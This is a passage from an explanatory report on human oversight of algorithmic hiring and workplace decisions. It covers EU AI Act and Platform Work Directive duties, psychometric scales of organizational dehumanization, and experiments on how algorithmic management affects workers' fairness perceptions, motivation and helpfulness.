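| Enable them to intervene or stop the system safely | Someone at the retailer must be able to halt the scoring |
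| For remote biometric identification, ensure that two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions | Does not apply |
| **Article 26, deployer** | |
| Follow the provider's instructions | Fails if they tell recruiters to read the application |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Doubtful, given the four hundred files |
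| Where it controls the input data, ensure that they are relevant and representative | The time of sending looks irrelevant |
| Monitor the system, report serious risks and incidents, and suspend use if necessary | A job for the analyst who compares monthly rejection rates |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | They may show how fast the recruiter worked |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work | Protects staff more than applicants |
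| Tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them | The applicant must learn of the software even if the recruiter reads her file properly |

Public authorities have to register their use as well, and some deployers must first assess the effects on fundamental rights.

A quick sign-off could pass most of these tests. Apart from the rule on biometric identification, Article 14 does not require anyone to check each result, and neither article sets a minimum time per file. The vendor could supply an override button and a warning about automation bias, and the retailer could train its recruiter for an afternoon, yet the recruiter could still spend only a few seconds on each application. The applicant's best argument would be that the recruiter lacked the "necessary support", because training is of little use without time to apply it. A retailer that performed every duty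 in the table could still be breaking Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the Act.

The Act offers her more than Article 22 does in one respect. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The right also covers decisions in which a person was really involved, so it partly meets Metikoš's complaint about the Amsterdam ruling.

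The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

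The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation's preamble, one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A retailer could therefore buy its scoring software in 2029 and have none of the duties in the table, if the vendor first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly redesigned it. Vendors update such products often, so the exemption may not last long. Public authorities get less leeway, because systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

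The same regulation weakened a duty that applied to all AI systems, including the retailer's. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any particular employee reaches a given level.

### Decisions about platform workers

The strongest European rules on human decisions protect people who work through digital platforms such as Uber. Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms must employ enough competent people to oversee their systems and give them the authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline those people for using that authority. This unusual protection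 is sensible, because overseers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to overrule the software often. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

Article 11 gives the worker a right to an explanation and to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons with them. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

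These rights cover decisions made with the support of software as well as fully automated ones, as Ponce Del Castillo (2026) notes in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*. A platform therefore cannot escape them by adding a person to the process, as it can under Article 22 of the GDPR. Ponce Del Castillo warns that cutting back the GDPR could still hurt platform workers, because they also use its access rights to gather evidence.

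A sign-off that takes a few seconds might satisfy the requirement that a human make the decision, since the directive does not use the word "meaningful" there. It would be harder to reconcile with the duty to provide enough competent staff. The platform would also have to give reasons and provide someone to discuss them with, which might have been difficult for Uber's team in Kraków.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government is late, drivers must rely largely on the GDPR in the meantime. The directive doesn't help the rejected applicant, because she applied for an ordinary job in accounts. If she had been delivering the retailer's parcels through an app, and its software had recommended closing her account, a person would have had to make the decision, give her the reasons in writing and answer any objection within two weeks.

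## Scales that measure whether people feel treated as less than human

A platform that evaluates how its systems affect workers, as the directive requires, could ask them whether they feel like objects. Psychologists have asked employees similar questions since at least 2011 and scored the answers, so that researchers can compare workplaces and look for what causes the feeling.

### Eleven statements about an employer

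Most studies use the Organizational Dehumanization Scale, which Caesens, Stinglhamber, Demoulin and De Wilde introduced in *Perceived organizational support and employees’ well-being* (2017). Brison, Stinglhamber and Caesens explain in *Organizational Dehumanization* that some of the eight questions in an older scale were about things other than dehumanization, such as how free employees were to make decisions.

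The team began with 22 statements about the mechanistic form of dehumanisation, drawing on Haslam, Nussbaum and earlier research on organisations. An expert on dehumanisation picked out the statements that seemed redundant, irrelevant or unclear. A management researcher who had interviewed people on a related topic advised on what the scale should cover, and the team kept 11. Employees rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their score is their average rating. One statement is "My organization considers me as a number". In others, the organisation treats the employee like a robot, takes an interest in her only when it needs her, or would readily replace her with a machine.

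When 1,209 former students of a Belgian university rated how much their employers treated them as less than human, the average score was 3.69, a little below the midpoint. People with higher scores were less satisfied with their jobs, more exhausted, and more likely to have headaches, poor sleep and similar complaints. Most respondents had a master's degree, so the results may not hold for warehouse packers.

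Some of the statements are more like predictions than reports of feelings. An employee who has read her company's accounts might agree that the company would replace her to make more profit, without feeling any less human.

Another statement was ambiguous. In *Validation of the Organizational Dehumanization Scale in Spanish-Speaking Contexts*, Ariño-Mateo, Ramírez-Vielma and colleagues (2022) translated the scale and gave it to 422 workers in Chile. Workers who agreed with the first statement, that the organisation makes employees feel that one worker is easily as good as any other, tended to report slightly less dehumanisation on the other ten. Some Chileans probably read it as praise for an employer who treats everyone as equals. The researchers dropped the statement, although it had worked like the others in Belgium and the three workers they interviewed beforehand had noticed no problem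 with it.

Kazazoglu, Sahin and colleagues (2026) thought a single score might hide important differences. For *Development and validation of a multidimensional organizational dehumanization scale*, they wrote 38 statements for academics in Türkiye and kept 34, which 581 people in two separate samples rated from 1 to 5. Of these, 21 concern devaluation, such as not getting the recognition one deserves, and 13 concern instrumentality, such as being a tool for the institution's purposes. The distinction could be useful because a professor whose university praises her for publications that raise its ranking could feel both valued and used.

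The evidence for two separate dimensions is rather weak. One factor accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the first sample's answers and a second added only 7 per cent, although a two-factor model fitted the second sample acceptably. Some of the devaluation statements also seem to be about something else. A lecturer who has missed a promotion may say that she lacks the recognition she deserves, but she is complaining that the university misjudged her merits, which still treats her as a person. Kazazoglu and colleagues have yet to compare their scale with measures of job satisfaction or burnout, so it is hard to tell how much of the devaluation score reflects ordinary discontent.

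### What a high alpha means

Researchers use several statements because anyone may misread one of them or answer it in a bad mood. If the statements all reflect the same thing, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, has a simple standardised form:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Ten statements with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 5 divided by 5.5, or 0.91. Alpha rises with the number of statements even if the average correlation stays the same. At 0.5, five statements give 0.83 and twenty give 0.95.

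The newer Turkish scale had a higher alpha (0.96 among academics) than the Belgian scale (0.94 among employees) because it is three times as long. The alphas imply an average correlation of about 0.41 between the 34 Turkish statements, compared with about 0.59 between the 11 Belgian ones. Busy employees may not finish a long questionnaire. Lagios and colleagues cut the Belgian scale to five statements in *When organizational dehumanization hits home* (2024) and found that the short version correlated strongly with the full one.

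A reliable scale may still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the retailer's staff rated ten differently worded versions of "I dislike working here". Each person's answers would be similar and alpha would be high, but the answers wouldn't show whether staff felt like objects. Statements that nearly repeat each other also raise alpha. The Belgian scale has one statement about being a tool for the organisation's own ends and another about being a tool devoted to its success, and anyone who agrees with the first can hardly reject the second. The researchers in Chile had to allow for the extra similarity between such pairs before their model fitted reasonably well.

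### Telling dehumanisation from dissatisfaction

In the Belgian survey, dehumanisation and job satisfaction had a correlation of −0.61, so the scale may just be measuring job dissatisfaction.

Factor analysis is the standard way to check whether the statements in a questionnaire measure one thing or several. It uses the correlations between answers to find a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would explain them. Each statement has a loading, which shows how closely answers to it follow a factor. If feeling like an object and disliking one's job were the same thing, the statements about both would load on one factor. Researchers can also specify in advance which statements belong together, then compare how well different groupings fit the data.

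Stinglhamber and colleagues did this with 39 statements about dehumanisation, support from the employer, job satisfaction, exhaustion and physical complaints. A model with five separate factors fitted much better than any model that merged some of them. The five-factor model scored 0.07 on a common index of misfit, and a model with a single factor scored 0.17. Values below 0.08 usually count as good. A model of the 11 dehumanisation statements alone fitted poorly on this index (0.13), perhaps because some of the statements are so alike, but it fitted well on other indices.

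So people answer the two sets of questions differently. This makes sense, because someone may feel like a robot at work and still be happy with her salary. In Chile the correlation with job satisfaction was only −0.30, although the study there used a different satisfaction questionnaire.

But factor analysis cannot show that "dehumanisation" is the right name for what the 11 statements have in common. Employees might give much the same answers if they simply thought their employer was greedy. Brison and colleagues distinguish dehumanisation from perceived exploitation, which is employees' belief that the organisation deliberately takes advantage of them. The distinction is reasonable in theory, but the Belgian survey did not measure exploitation, so it could not test whether employees make the same distinction.

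### Older employees and algorithmic evaluation

Qiu, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, used the Belgian scale to study employees evaluated by software. They recruited staff aged 45 or over at 12 banks, insurers and securities firms in China, where automated systems track sales, rank customer service and flag rule breaches. The employees answered three questionnaires about a month apart, first on how far they thought algorithms assessed their work, then on dehumanisation, and finally on job satisfaction. Of the 400 who began, 223 gave usable answers to all three.

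The researchers fitted a mediation model, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables runs through a third. Each extra point of perceived algorithmic evaluation, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.365 more points of dehumanisation, and each extra point of dehumanisation was associated with 0.496 fewer points of satisfaction. The product of the two is an indirect effect of about −0.18. Once the model accounted for dehumanisation, algorithmic evaluation had almost no remaining relationship with satisfaction. This pattern is consistent with the idea that algorithmic evaluation makes people less satisfied because it makes them feel like objects.

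The result also fits other explanations. The researchers did not randomly assign employees to algorithmic or human evaluation, so a harsh manager who often quotes the dashboard could have made employees notice the algorithm, feel like tools and dislike their jobs. Spacing out the questionnaires does not fully address this, because the researchers measured dehumanisation only in the second and satisfaction only in the third, and so could not see whether either had changed. Someone who was already unhappy in the first month might have answered negatively all three times.

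Caesens, Nguyen and Stinglhamber (2019), in *Abusive supervision and organizational dehumanization*, used a better design for this purpose, a cross-lagged panel, in which researchers measure both variables more than once and test whether the earlier level of one predicts the later level of the other, after adjusting for the other's starting level. They found that abusive supervision came before dehumanisation. This design cannot rule out every hidden cause, so researchers also run experiments that vary who makes the decision, as Caesens, Brison and colleagues (2026) do for résumé screening in *The impact of algorithmic resume screening on applicants’ perceptions*.

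On average, the Chinese employees reported little dehumanisation (2.09 out of 5) and high satisfaction (4.24). They also scored only 1.95 for algorithmic evaluation, although the researchers had chosen them because algorithmic systems managed their performance. Either the software was less prominent in their work than their employers thought, or the questions, which another team had written for app workers, did not suit bank staff. *Algorithmic management* (Röttgen, Dzaack and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a scale of how far workers think algorithms have taken over the steps of managing them, tested on both conventional employees and platform workers. This scale also measures perceptions, so finding out how much the software actually does would require the systems' own logs.

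Qiu and colleagues also found that algorithmic evaluation was less strongly linked to dehumanisation among people with a proactive personality, who tend to take the initiative. This result is less secure because it fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers allowed for job roles, and because proactive employees reported more dehumanisation overall. The researchers suggest that such people end up in jobs with more targets and measurement.

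### How observers see people

All these scales record how people think an organisation sees them. Researchers use other measures for how an observer, such as a recruiter, sees someone else.

The bluntest instrument is the "Ascent of Man" slider, which the psychologist Nour Kteily and his colleagues introduced in 2015. Participants see a row of silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human, and place a group of people along it on a scale from 0 to 100. Many participants place groups below 100. The slider suits studies of animalistic dehumanisation and open hostility between groups. It would probably reveal nothing about the recruiter, who would put every applicant at 100.

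Mind-attribution ratings are more promising. Participants rate how much a person can feel pain, fear or pleasure, for example, and how well that person can plan, remember and exercise self-control. Low ratings for feeling come close to capturing mechanistic dehumanisation. A subtler method uses the theory of infrahumanisation. As Ariño-Mateo and colleagues summarise it, people readily accept that outsiders feel the basic emotions that humans share with animals, but tend to reserve more complex emotions for their own group. A researcher could therefore ask whether the recruiter expects a rejected applicant to feel regret or humiliation as well as anger.

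Experiments with such measures suggest that the work people do affects how others see them. According to Brison and colleagues, people are more likely to see workers as objects when the job is repetitive, fragmented and dependent on a machine. The recruiter's job fits this description at least as well as anything the applicant does. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review from 2026, cites experimental evidence that people may seem less human when the AI agents beside them seem more human. If that is right, a retailer that replaced its scoring software with a humanlike AI interviewer might make its recruiters look more mechanical.

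These ratings can also miss the applicant's complaint, which is that nobody considered at the time that she could feel disappointed. If a researcher asks the recruiter whether she can, the question itself makes the recruiter think about it, and the recruiter will say yes. Low ratings are not always a bad sign either, since some researchers argue that a little detachment protects medical staff from burnout.

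### Feeling wronged and being wronged

A low score does not show that an organisation treats people well, because people may not know they have been wronged or may have come to expect nothing better. The Dutch tax office, for example, wronged parents without their knowledge when its model gave them higher risk scores for lacking Dutch citizenship. Brison and colleagues describe a study in which Vietnamese employees felt less dehumanised than British ones. The researchers explained this by saying that Vietnamese culture encourages employees to devote themselves to the organisation and places less importance on their individuality. If so, the lower score reflects lower expectations rather than better treatment.

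People can also feel degraded by a fair process. An exam candidate identified by number may feel reduced to a number, although anonymity protects her from the examiner's prejudices. Scores can also change when the treatment stays the same. Before surveying employees, Stinglhamber and colleagues had 194 psychology students read a report, supposedly by student representatives, on how well the faculty supported its students. Those who read that most students felt unsupported gave the faculty an average dehumanisation score of 3.68, compared with 3.28 among those who read the opposite, although the faculty had treated both groups alike.

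Employees may also wrongly blame their employer for how colleagues treat them. In a further survey, of 423 people, Brison and Caesens found that those who were ignored at work tended to feel more dehumanised by the organisation, and that a frustrated need to belong partly explained the link. An employer may be responsible for a culture in which colleagues shun one another, but it may also be unaware of the problem.

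An employer could lower its score by hiring people who mind less, so the score does not measure the wrong done to employees. If the result about proactive employees holds up, the bank could keep its dashboards as they are and recruit staff who see them as a challenge. Its average might then fall even though it showed its employees no more respect than before.

Defenders of the scales can accept all this and still count reported experience as evidence. Employees often know things that managers and auditors do not, such as whether anyone listened to an objection or whether the person reviewing a decision had the power to change it. Long before a Royal Commission said so, people who received Robodebt's letters knew that nobody had phoned their employers. Their feelings could have been mistaken, but we do not usually ignore witnesses just because they could be wrong.

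The scores also correlate with things that employees do not report themselves. Brison and colleagues cite studies in which people with higher scores were absent more often and got lower performance ratings from their supervisors. In the study of the five-statement scale, relatives of employees who felt more dehumanised noticed more conflict between work and family. These findings make it unlikely that employees are only grumbling when they answer. They do not show that the employer did anything wrong, since someone with a baseless grievance may also stay at home. But the distress is bad for the employee whatever its cause, and a decent employer would want to know about it.

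The reply works best for comparisons between similar people who know how the organisation treats them. If two branches of a bank have similar staff and the same software, but employees feel much more like objects in one branch, somebody should find out what that branch's managers are doing. The reply works much less well for low scores among people who don't know how they were treated. If the retailer sent a suitably reworded version of the 11 statements to everyone it rejected last year, the scores could be low because applicants who received a polite email and never heard about the software would have little to complain about.

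## Experiments on what algorithmic decisions do to people

To find out whether the machine itself adds harm, researchers have to compare people who received a decision from software with people who received the same decision from a person. Such comparisons are scarce. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a November 2026 review of AI hazards at work, covers 216 sources. Only 28 of them deal with the dehumanisation of workers, and seven of those are primary research. The review found 52 primary studies on stress and overwork.

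### What people say about automated decisions

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) is a widely cited early study from Oxford. The researchers asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud while they read 15 short cases. In each case, a computer had made a decision against someone, such as refusing a loan or a promotion, or freezing a bank account. Many participants found the process impersonal. One said sarcastically that the refused promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee". Another complained that there was no sense of negotiation, and several disliked judging someone by what other people had done, which is also Orwat's objection to such systems.

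Others saw nothing wrong. One participant accepted the decision to refuse a loan to someone with existing debts, and another thought it made no sense to call a computer unfair when it only does what people tell it to do. A third held both views, saying that the man deserved the result by the model's standards but that a court would have wanted to know his circumstances.

Binns and colleagues then tested four ways of explaining a decision online:

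- how much each piece of information counted for or against the person
- what would have had to be different for the result to change
- the most similar past customer, and how that customer turned out
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation

They divided 325 people into five groups. Four groups each saw one style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw no explanations. The style made little difference. In the loan cases it accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in how fair people thought the process was. The figure was about 8 per cent among a further 65 people who saw all four styles applied to the same case. These people liked the comparison with a past customer least, especially next to an explanation of what would have changed the result, which is the kind the EU's Court of Justice later suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But most rejected people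 get only one explanation, so the weaker result, from the groups that saw a single style, is probably the better guide.

The study's main weakness for judging the effect of using a machine is that no case had a human decision-maker for comparison. People might have complained just as much about a bank manager. The researchers also dropped questions about whether people had been able to express their views, because pilot participants found them hard to apply to a computer and an imaginary case. The study therefore reports remarks about dignity but does not measure it.

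### Workers who help each other less

Granulo and Caprioli (2024), in *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, tested whether people managed by an algorithm become less willing to help others than people managed by a human. They report five studies with 3,153 participants, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) is the research team's account of a field experiment in which about 1,000 freelancers on an online platform wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. The researchers randomly assigned each freelancer either an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate them, and afterwards invited the freelancers to advise others on writing slogans. Those assigned the algorithm gave roughly 20 per cent less advice, and their advice was worse, although their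 own slogans were about as good as the other group's.

Granulo and Caprioli attribute the difference to objectification, arguing that people managed by algorithms come to see others more as objects and so help them less. The harm would then fall on colleagues, who may have no contact with the algorithm. If the retailer's software also tracked how fast its recruiter cleared files, the recruiter might start to see applicants more as objects too, though the researchers did not test this.

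The evidence that objectification explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers could assign managers at random, but they could not assign people to objectify others, so something else may link the manager to the advice. For example, a freelancer who has just been guided by a person may want to pass the favour on, while one whose work an algorithm has judged may think tips from a human are not much use. Giving advice to other freelancers on a platform is also a fairly minor form of help compared with staying late to finish a colleague's shift.

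In another experiment, participants read about a manager who either evaluated staff or planned their schedules, and who did so either alone or with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced willingness to help only when the task was evaluation, even though a human was still in charge. A further study that directly tested human involvement had the same result. These findings suggest that decision support can do harm even when a person signs off, and that people object more to being judged by software than to having it plan their schedules, although the participants were only imagining a workplace.

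Regularly meeting colleagues seemed to help. In a survey of transport and logistics workers, the team found a weaker link between algorithmic management and unhelpfulness among those who did so. The team recommends shared break rooms, which would cost an employer much less than replacing the software.

### Lower pay and minimum targets

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly little resentment of algorithmic management, though we might expect people to resent it if it makes them feel like objects. They recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in a virtual factory, in three ten-minute rounds. After each round a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned the worker 0, 20 or 50 cents. The researchers randomly assigned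 each worker to one of four kinds of manager.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Perceived fairness, compared with a human manager | Motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human player | 29 cents | – | – |
| Human who saw an AI recommendation | 26 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI using rules about progress in the game | 18 cents | No difference | No clear difference |
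| AI trained on strangers' ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Lower | Lower |

Workers rated by a human manager thought the rating unfair if it was lower than the one they had given themselves, and fair if it was higher. The difference between the two ratings mattered much less when the rating came from the rule-based AI. It mattered again when a human delivered the rating after seeing the same AI's recommendation, so the workers seem to have been reacting to who delivered it.

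The human managers rated workers more generously than the rule-based AI did, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of having a human or an AI as manager. The human managers rated 46 per cent of performances as advanced, although only 31 per cent of workers had rated themselves that highly. The rule-based AI rated 1 per cent as advanced. Comparing workers with the same gap between their own rating and the manager's corrects for some of this difference, but a worker whom a generous human rated down may well have played worse than one whom a strict program rated down.

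The claim about motivation is also less secure than the title implies. The estimated change under the rule-based AI was −0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. Under the harsher AI it was −0.14, which Dong and colleagues count as a real fall. The interval for the rule-based AI includes −0.14, so the data can't rule out an equally large fall there. The participants were mostly young men who spent about 40 minutes playing a game they liked, which is a poor model of a warehouse job.

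Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, came much closer to holding the treatment constant. Their 244 workers, nearly all students in Vienna, spent five rounds of 90 seconds dragging sliders to the middle of a line. Each had a partner who earned money from the work. Before every round, either the partner or an algorithm decided whether the worker had to reach a minimum target, which was 4, 13 or 26 sliders out of 50. Whether the partner or the algorithm had imposed the target, a worker who missed it earned nothing for that round.

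Compared with rounds that had no target, targets raised output when the partner set them but not when the algorithm did. But the difference between these two effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058), and workers with a target did equally well whoever had set it. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which used only the first round, the researchers found no effects on output.

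If anything, workers viewed targets more favourably when the algorithm imposed them. They rated its decision to impose a target 58 out of 100 for benevolence, compared with 51 for the partner's decision. They rated their motivation under a target 3.8 out of 5 with the algorithm and 3.4 with the partner. However, workers in the algorithm group reported feeling more exhausted. Afterwards, each worker could entrust some money to the partner in the hope of getting some back. Workers who had faced targets were less likely to send anything, with no clear difference between targets set by the partner and those set by the algorithm. Some workers may have blamed the partner for the algorithm's decision.

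The algorithm in the Vienna experiment was a coin toss, although the workers did not know that. It used no data about them and did not evaluate them, so it could hardly have reduced them to a score. Missing a target cost a typical worker less than two euros. The experiment is good evidence that people do not much mind a machine imposing a small, clear rule, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to a machine that rates them. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) also compared human and automated targets. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, people in that study chose more effort when a human manager had set the threshold for a bonus, but they only stated how much effort they would pay for and did no actual work.

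### Acceptance or harm

Workers who take a machine's low rating calmly may have good reason to. A low rating from a spiteful manager costs an employee money and also insults her, whereas a program cannot despise anyone. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to see disrespect in an impersonal system. If so, the workers were right about their situation, and automation had spared them a common kind of mistreatment by managers.

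But resentment also protects people's pay. A manager who marks everyone down faces complaints, sulking and resignations, and so has a reason to be fair. Dong and colleagues fear that systems which provoke no such reaction allow "silent exploitation". Their workers could not talk to one another, so those paid 18 cents could not find out that others were getting 29.

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies, cites an experiment by A. J. Wang in which people were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes from an algorithm than from a human. Calm reactions to algorithmic decisions are hardest to defend when the decision is plainly wrong, as in this case, because discrimination harms its victims just as much when nobody is angry about it.

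An employer could deliberately make employees calmer about an algorithm's failures. Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises*, found that giving an algorithmic manager human-like traits softened people's reactions when it broke a promise. They present this as a benefit but worry that it could undermine accountability. An employee who never gets her promised bonus loses the same amount of money even if the system has a name and a friendly manner.

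One way to tell acceptance from harm would be to give Dong's workers the missing information at the end, including what human managers had paid for similar work, and then ask again whether they had been treated fairly. If they were still content, it would be reasonable to say they had accepted their treatment, but if they were furious, they had been calm earlier mostly because they lacked this information.

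### Machines that seem to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that machines that seem more human make other people seem less human. They call the process assimilation. People who watch a robot dance begin to attribute something like a mind to it, and so see robots and people as more similar. But the robot still seems to have less of a mind than a person does, so the comparison lowers their view of people.

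The table gives four of their five main studies, all with participants from an online research panel. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Participants | What they saw or read | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes (1 to 7) | 3.04 after dancing, 2.64 after parkour (*d* = 0.38) |
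| 451 | The same videos, with a description of the robot's abilities as either ordinary or superhuman, such as X-ray vision | Dehumanisation of people in general (1 to 7) | Ordinary: 3.32 after dancing, 2.99 after parkour (*d* = 0.32). Superhuman: 2.83 and 3.16 (*d* = −0.37) |
| 651 | A therapy program that responds to emotions, a medical diagnosis program or a survey program | Dehumanisation of people in general (1 to 7) | 3.12 for therapy, 2.92 for diagnosis (*d* = 0.17), 2.86 for the survey (*d* = 0.21) |
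| 280 | An article about AI's emotional abilities, or one about its emotional limits | Humanness of a random stranger (0 to 100), and choice of an Amazon or Costco gift card after reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses | 78 after abilities, 83 after limits (*d* = 0.27). 65 and 52 per cent chose Amazon |

The reversal in the second study is the best evidence for assimilation. A robot with X-ray vision is obviously not a person, so participants seem to have contrasted people with it and seen them as more human. If participants had felt inferior to the machine instead, the superhuman robot should have made people look even less human.

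Some of the measures can be interpreted in other ways. The top of the humanness scale was a "fully developed, mentally and emotionally mature human", and a stranger can fall short of that without being less human. Participants who had just read about astonishing advances in AI may have warmed to Amazon because it is a technology company. Kim and McGill also measured everything within minutes, so the effect may not last until the next day. Their *Methodological Details Appendix* reports another study in which people gave less to charity after exposure to AI agents that looked more human.

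None of this applies directly to the retailer's scoring software. Kim and McGill compared more human-like machines with less human-like ones, rather than machines with people, and none of their participants was waiting for a decision. The diagnosis program most resembles the software because it analyses records and shows no feeling, and it had no more effect than the survey program. The therapy program is more like the imagined AI interviewer that asks the applicant about her father. Kim and McGill's results therefore count against Fousiani and colleagues' suggestion to make algorithmic managers more human-like.

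Kim and McGill repeated their first result with 202 people and a smart mirror for home workouts (*d* = 0.40), but no independent team appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) supports the first step of their argument, because a more human-like design made an AI system seem more human. The design did not change what users thought of the system's competence, and its effects on trust and engagement were not the same everywhere. The second step, from how people see the machine to how they see other people, still rests largely on Kim and McGill's own findings.

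*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) tests whether people would deny human traits to a robot that nobody could tell from a person, just because it is not biological. In one experiment, 201 participants saw a picture of a woman and were told either that she was human or that she represented a future robot. If people rate even a perfect robot lower, the gap that Kim and McGill's account depends on will not disappear as machines improve. The Oxford Internet Institute's *the social effects of ai interaction* describes a project to follow users of language models over several months and see whether they come to value other people less. Following them for that long would at least show whether the effect outlasts an online questionnaire.

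People may also see the user of the software as less human. *Extended AI Aversion: People Deny Humanness to AI Users* includes a scenario about James, a manager who has an algorithm evaluate applicants' video interviews. Based on the finding in the paper's title, the applicant might see the retailer's recruiter as less human for relying on the score, whatever the recruiter thinks of her.

### Whether a reviewer or an appeal helps

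The experiments that Starke and colleagues reviewed give mixed support to the idea that a human reviewer repairs some of the damage done by algorithmic decisions. Newman and colleagues found that human oversight made an algorithmic decision about staff seem fairer, but still less fair than a decision by a human alone. Nagtegaal found that people thought a combination of human and algorithm was fairest for complex decisions. R. Wang and colleagues found that varying how much humans were involved in building and using an algorithm made no significant difference.

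Control over the result seems to work better. In a study by M. K. Lee and colleagues, participants thought an algorithmic process for dividing resources was fairer once they could adjust the division and so overrule the algorithm. This fits Martini and Nink's view that a person needs an effective way to defend herself. Adjusting the result is not quite an appeal, however, because the participants changed it themselves and did not have to persuade anyone.

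All of these studies measured fairness, which is a poor substitute for measuring whether people feel heard. An applicant may think a blind exam perfectly fair without feeling that anyone listened to her. Experiments on whether a reviewer or an appeal makes a rejected person feel heard are hard to find. Dong and colleagues' experiment included a human who saw the AI's recommendation, but they switched off communication between workers and managers, so nobody could be heard. The importance of the interview that distinguished the fourth Uber driver from the other three therefore rests on a judge's reasoning and common sense, with little experimental evidence either way. An appeal might even make things worse for someone who spends an evening writing it and gets the same answer back in a minute.

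### When people prefer an algorithm

Fourteen of the studies in Starke and colleagues' review compared how fair people consider human and algorithmic decisions, and their findings conflict. In one survey, 54 per cent expected AI to make the fairer decision and 33 per cent expected a human to. Participants in another study thought university admissions were fairer when an algorithm made the decisions. But people tended to prefer humans for hiring and criminal justice, mainly because they believed algorithms ignore context and qualities that are hard to measure.

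The kind of task explains some of the disagreement. M. K. Lee found that people thought algorithms and humans equally fair at mechanical tasks, but humans fairer at tasks that seemed to need intuition or judgement. In Nagtegaal's study, participants preferred humans for complex decisions and algorithms for simple ones, where they saw human bias as the greater danger. On these findings, people would accept the retailer's software for checking whether an applicant has an accounting certificate, but not for deciding what to infer from a job she held for five months. Araujo and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well, because their respondents thought algorithms fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice.

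How fair people find an automated decision also depends on who would decide instead. In an American experiment on policing, black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer, but only when the alternative was a police force in which their group lacked representation. They had a specific reason to distrust that force. Asking people in general terms whether they want a human decision leaves out who that human would be.

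Two studies in the review also found that people think an algorithm is fairer when it favours them, so the woman with a score of 90 would probably have fewer objections than the one with 31.

These preferences may already be out of date. Starke and colleagues searched for studies in March 2021, before most people had talked to a language model. People who have since used one may no longer believe that software ignores context. More than half of the studies came from the United States, and many asked about imaginary decisions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance*, people who have algorithmic managers are often more positive about them than people who only imagine having one. But Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite research in real workplaces that found substantial harm, including a feeling of being reduced to data points.

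### Separating the machine from the treatment

The retailer could run a better experiment than any of these without deceiving anyone. It would have both the software and a recruiter assess every application, then select the applicants whom both would reject. For each of these applicants, it would choose at random whether to act on the software's decision or the recruiter's, and truthfully tell the applicant which it had used. Both groups would receive the same decision in an email with the same wording.

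That would isolate the effect of the machine. To compare it with the effect of the treatment, the retailer would also have to vary how much attention applicants get. Half of each group would receive only the short email. The other half would first receive the reasons and an interview, with the software or the recruiter, that could still change the result. Some applicants would win a job through the interview and feel better for that reason alone, so the researchers could ask after the interview, but before applicants learned the outcome, whether they felt heard or felt like a number. Those who got only the email would answer at the same stage, before the retailer's final decision.

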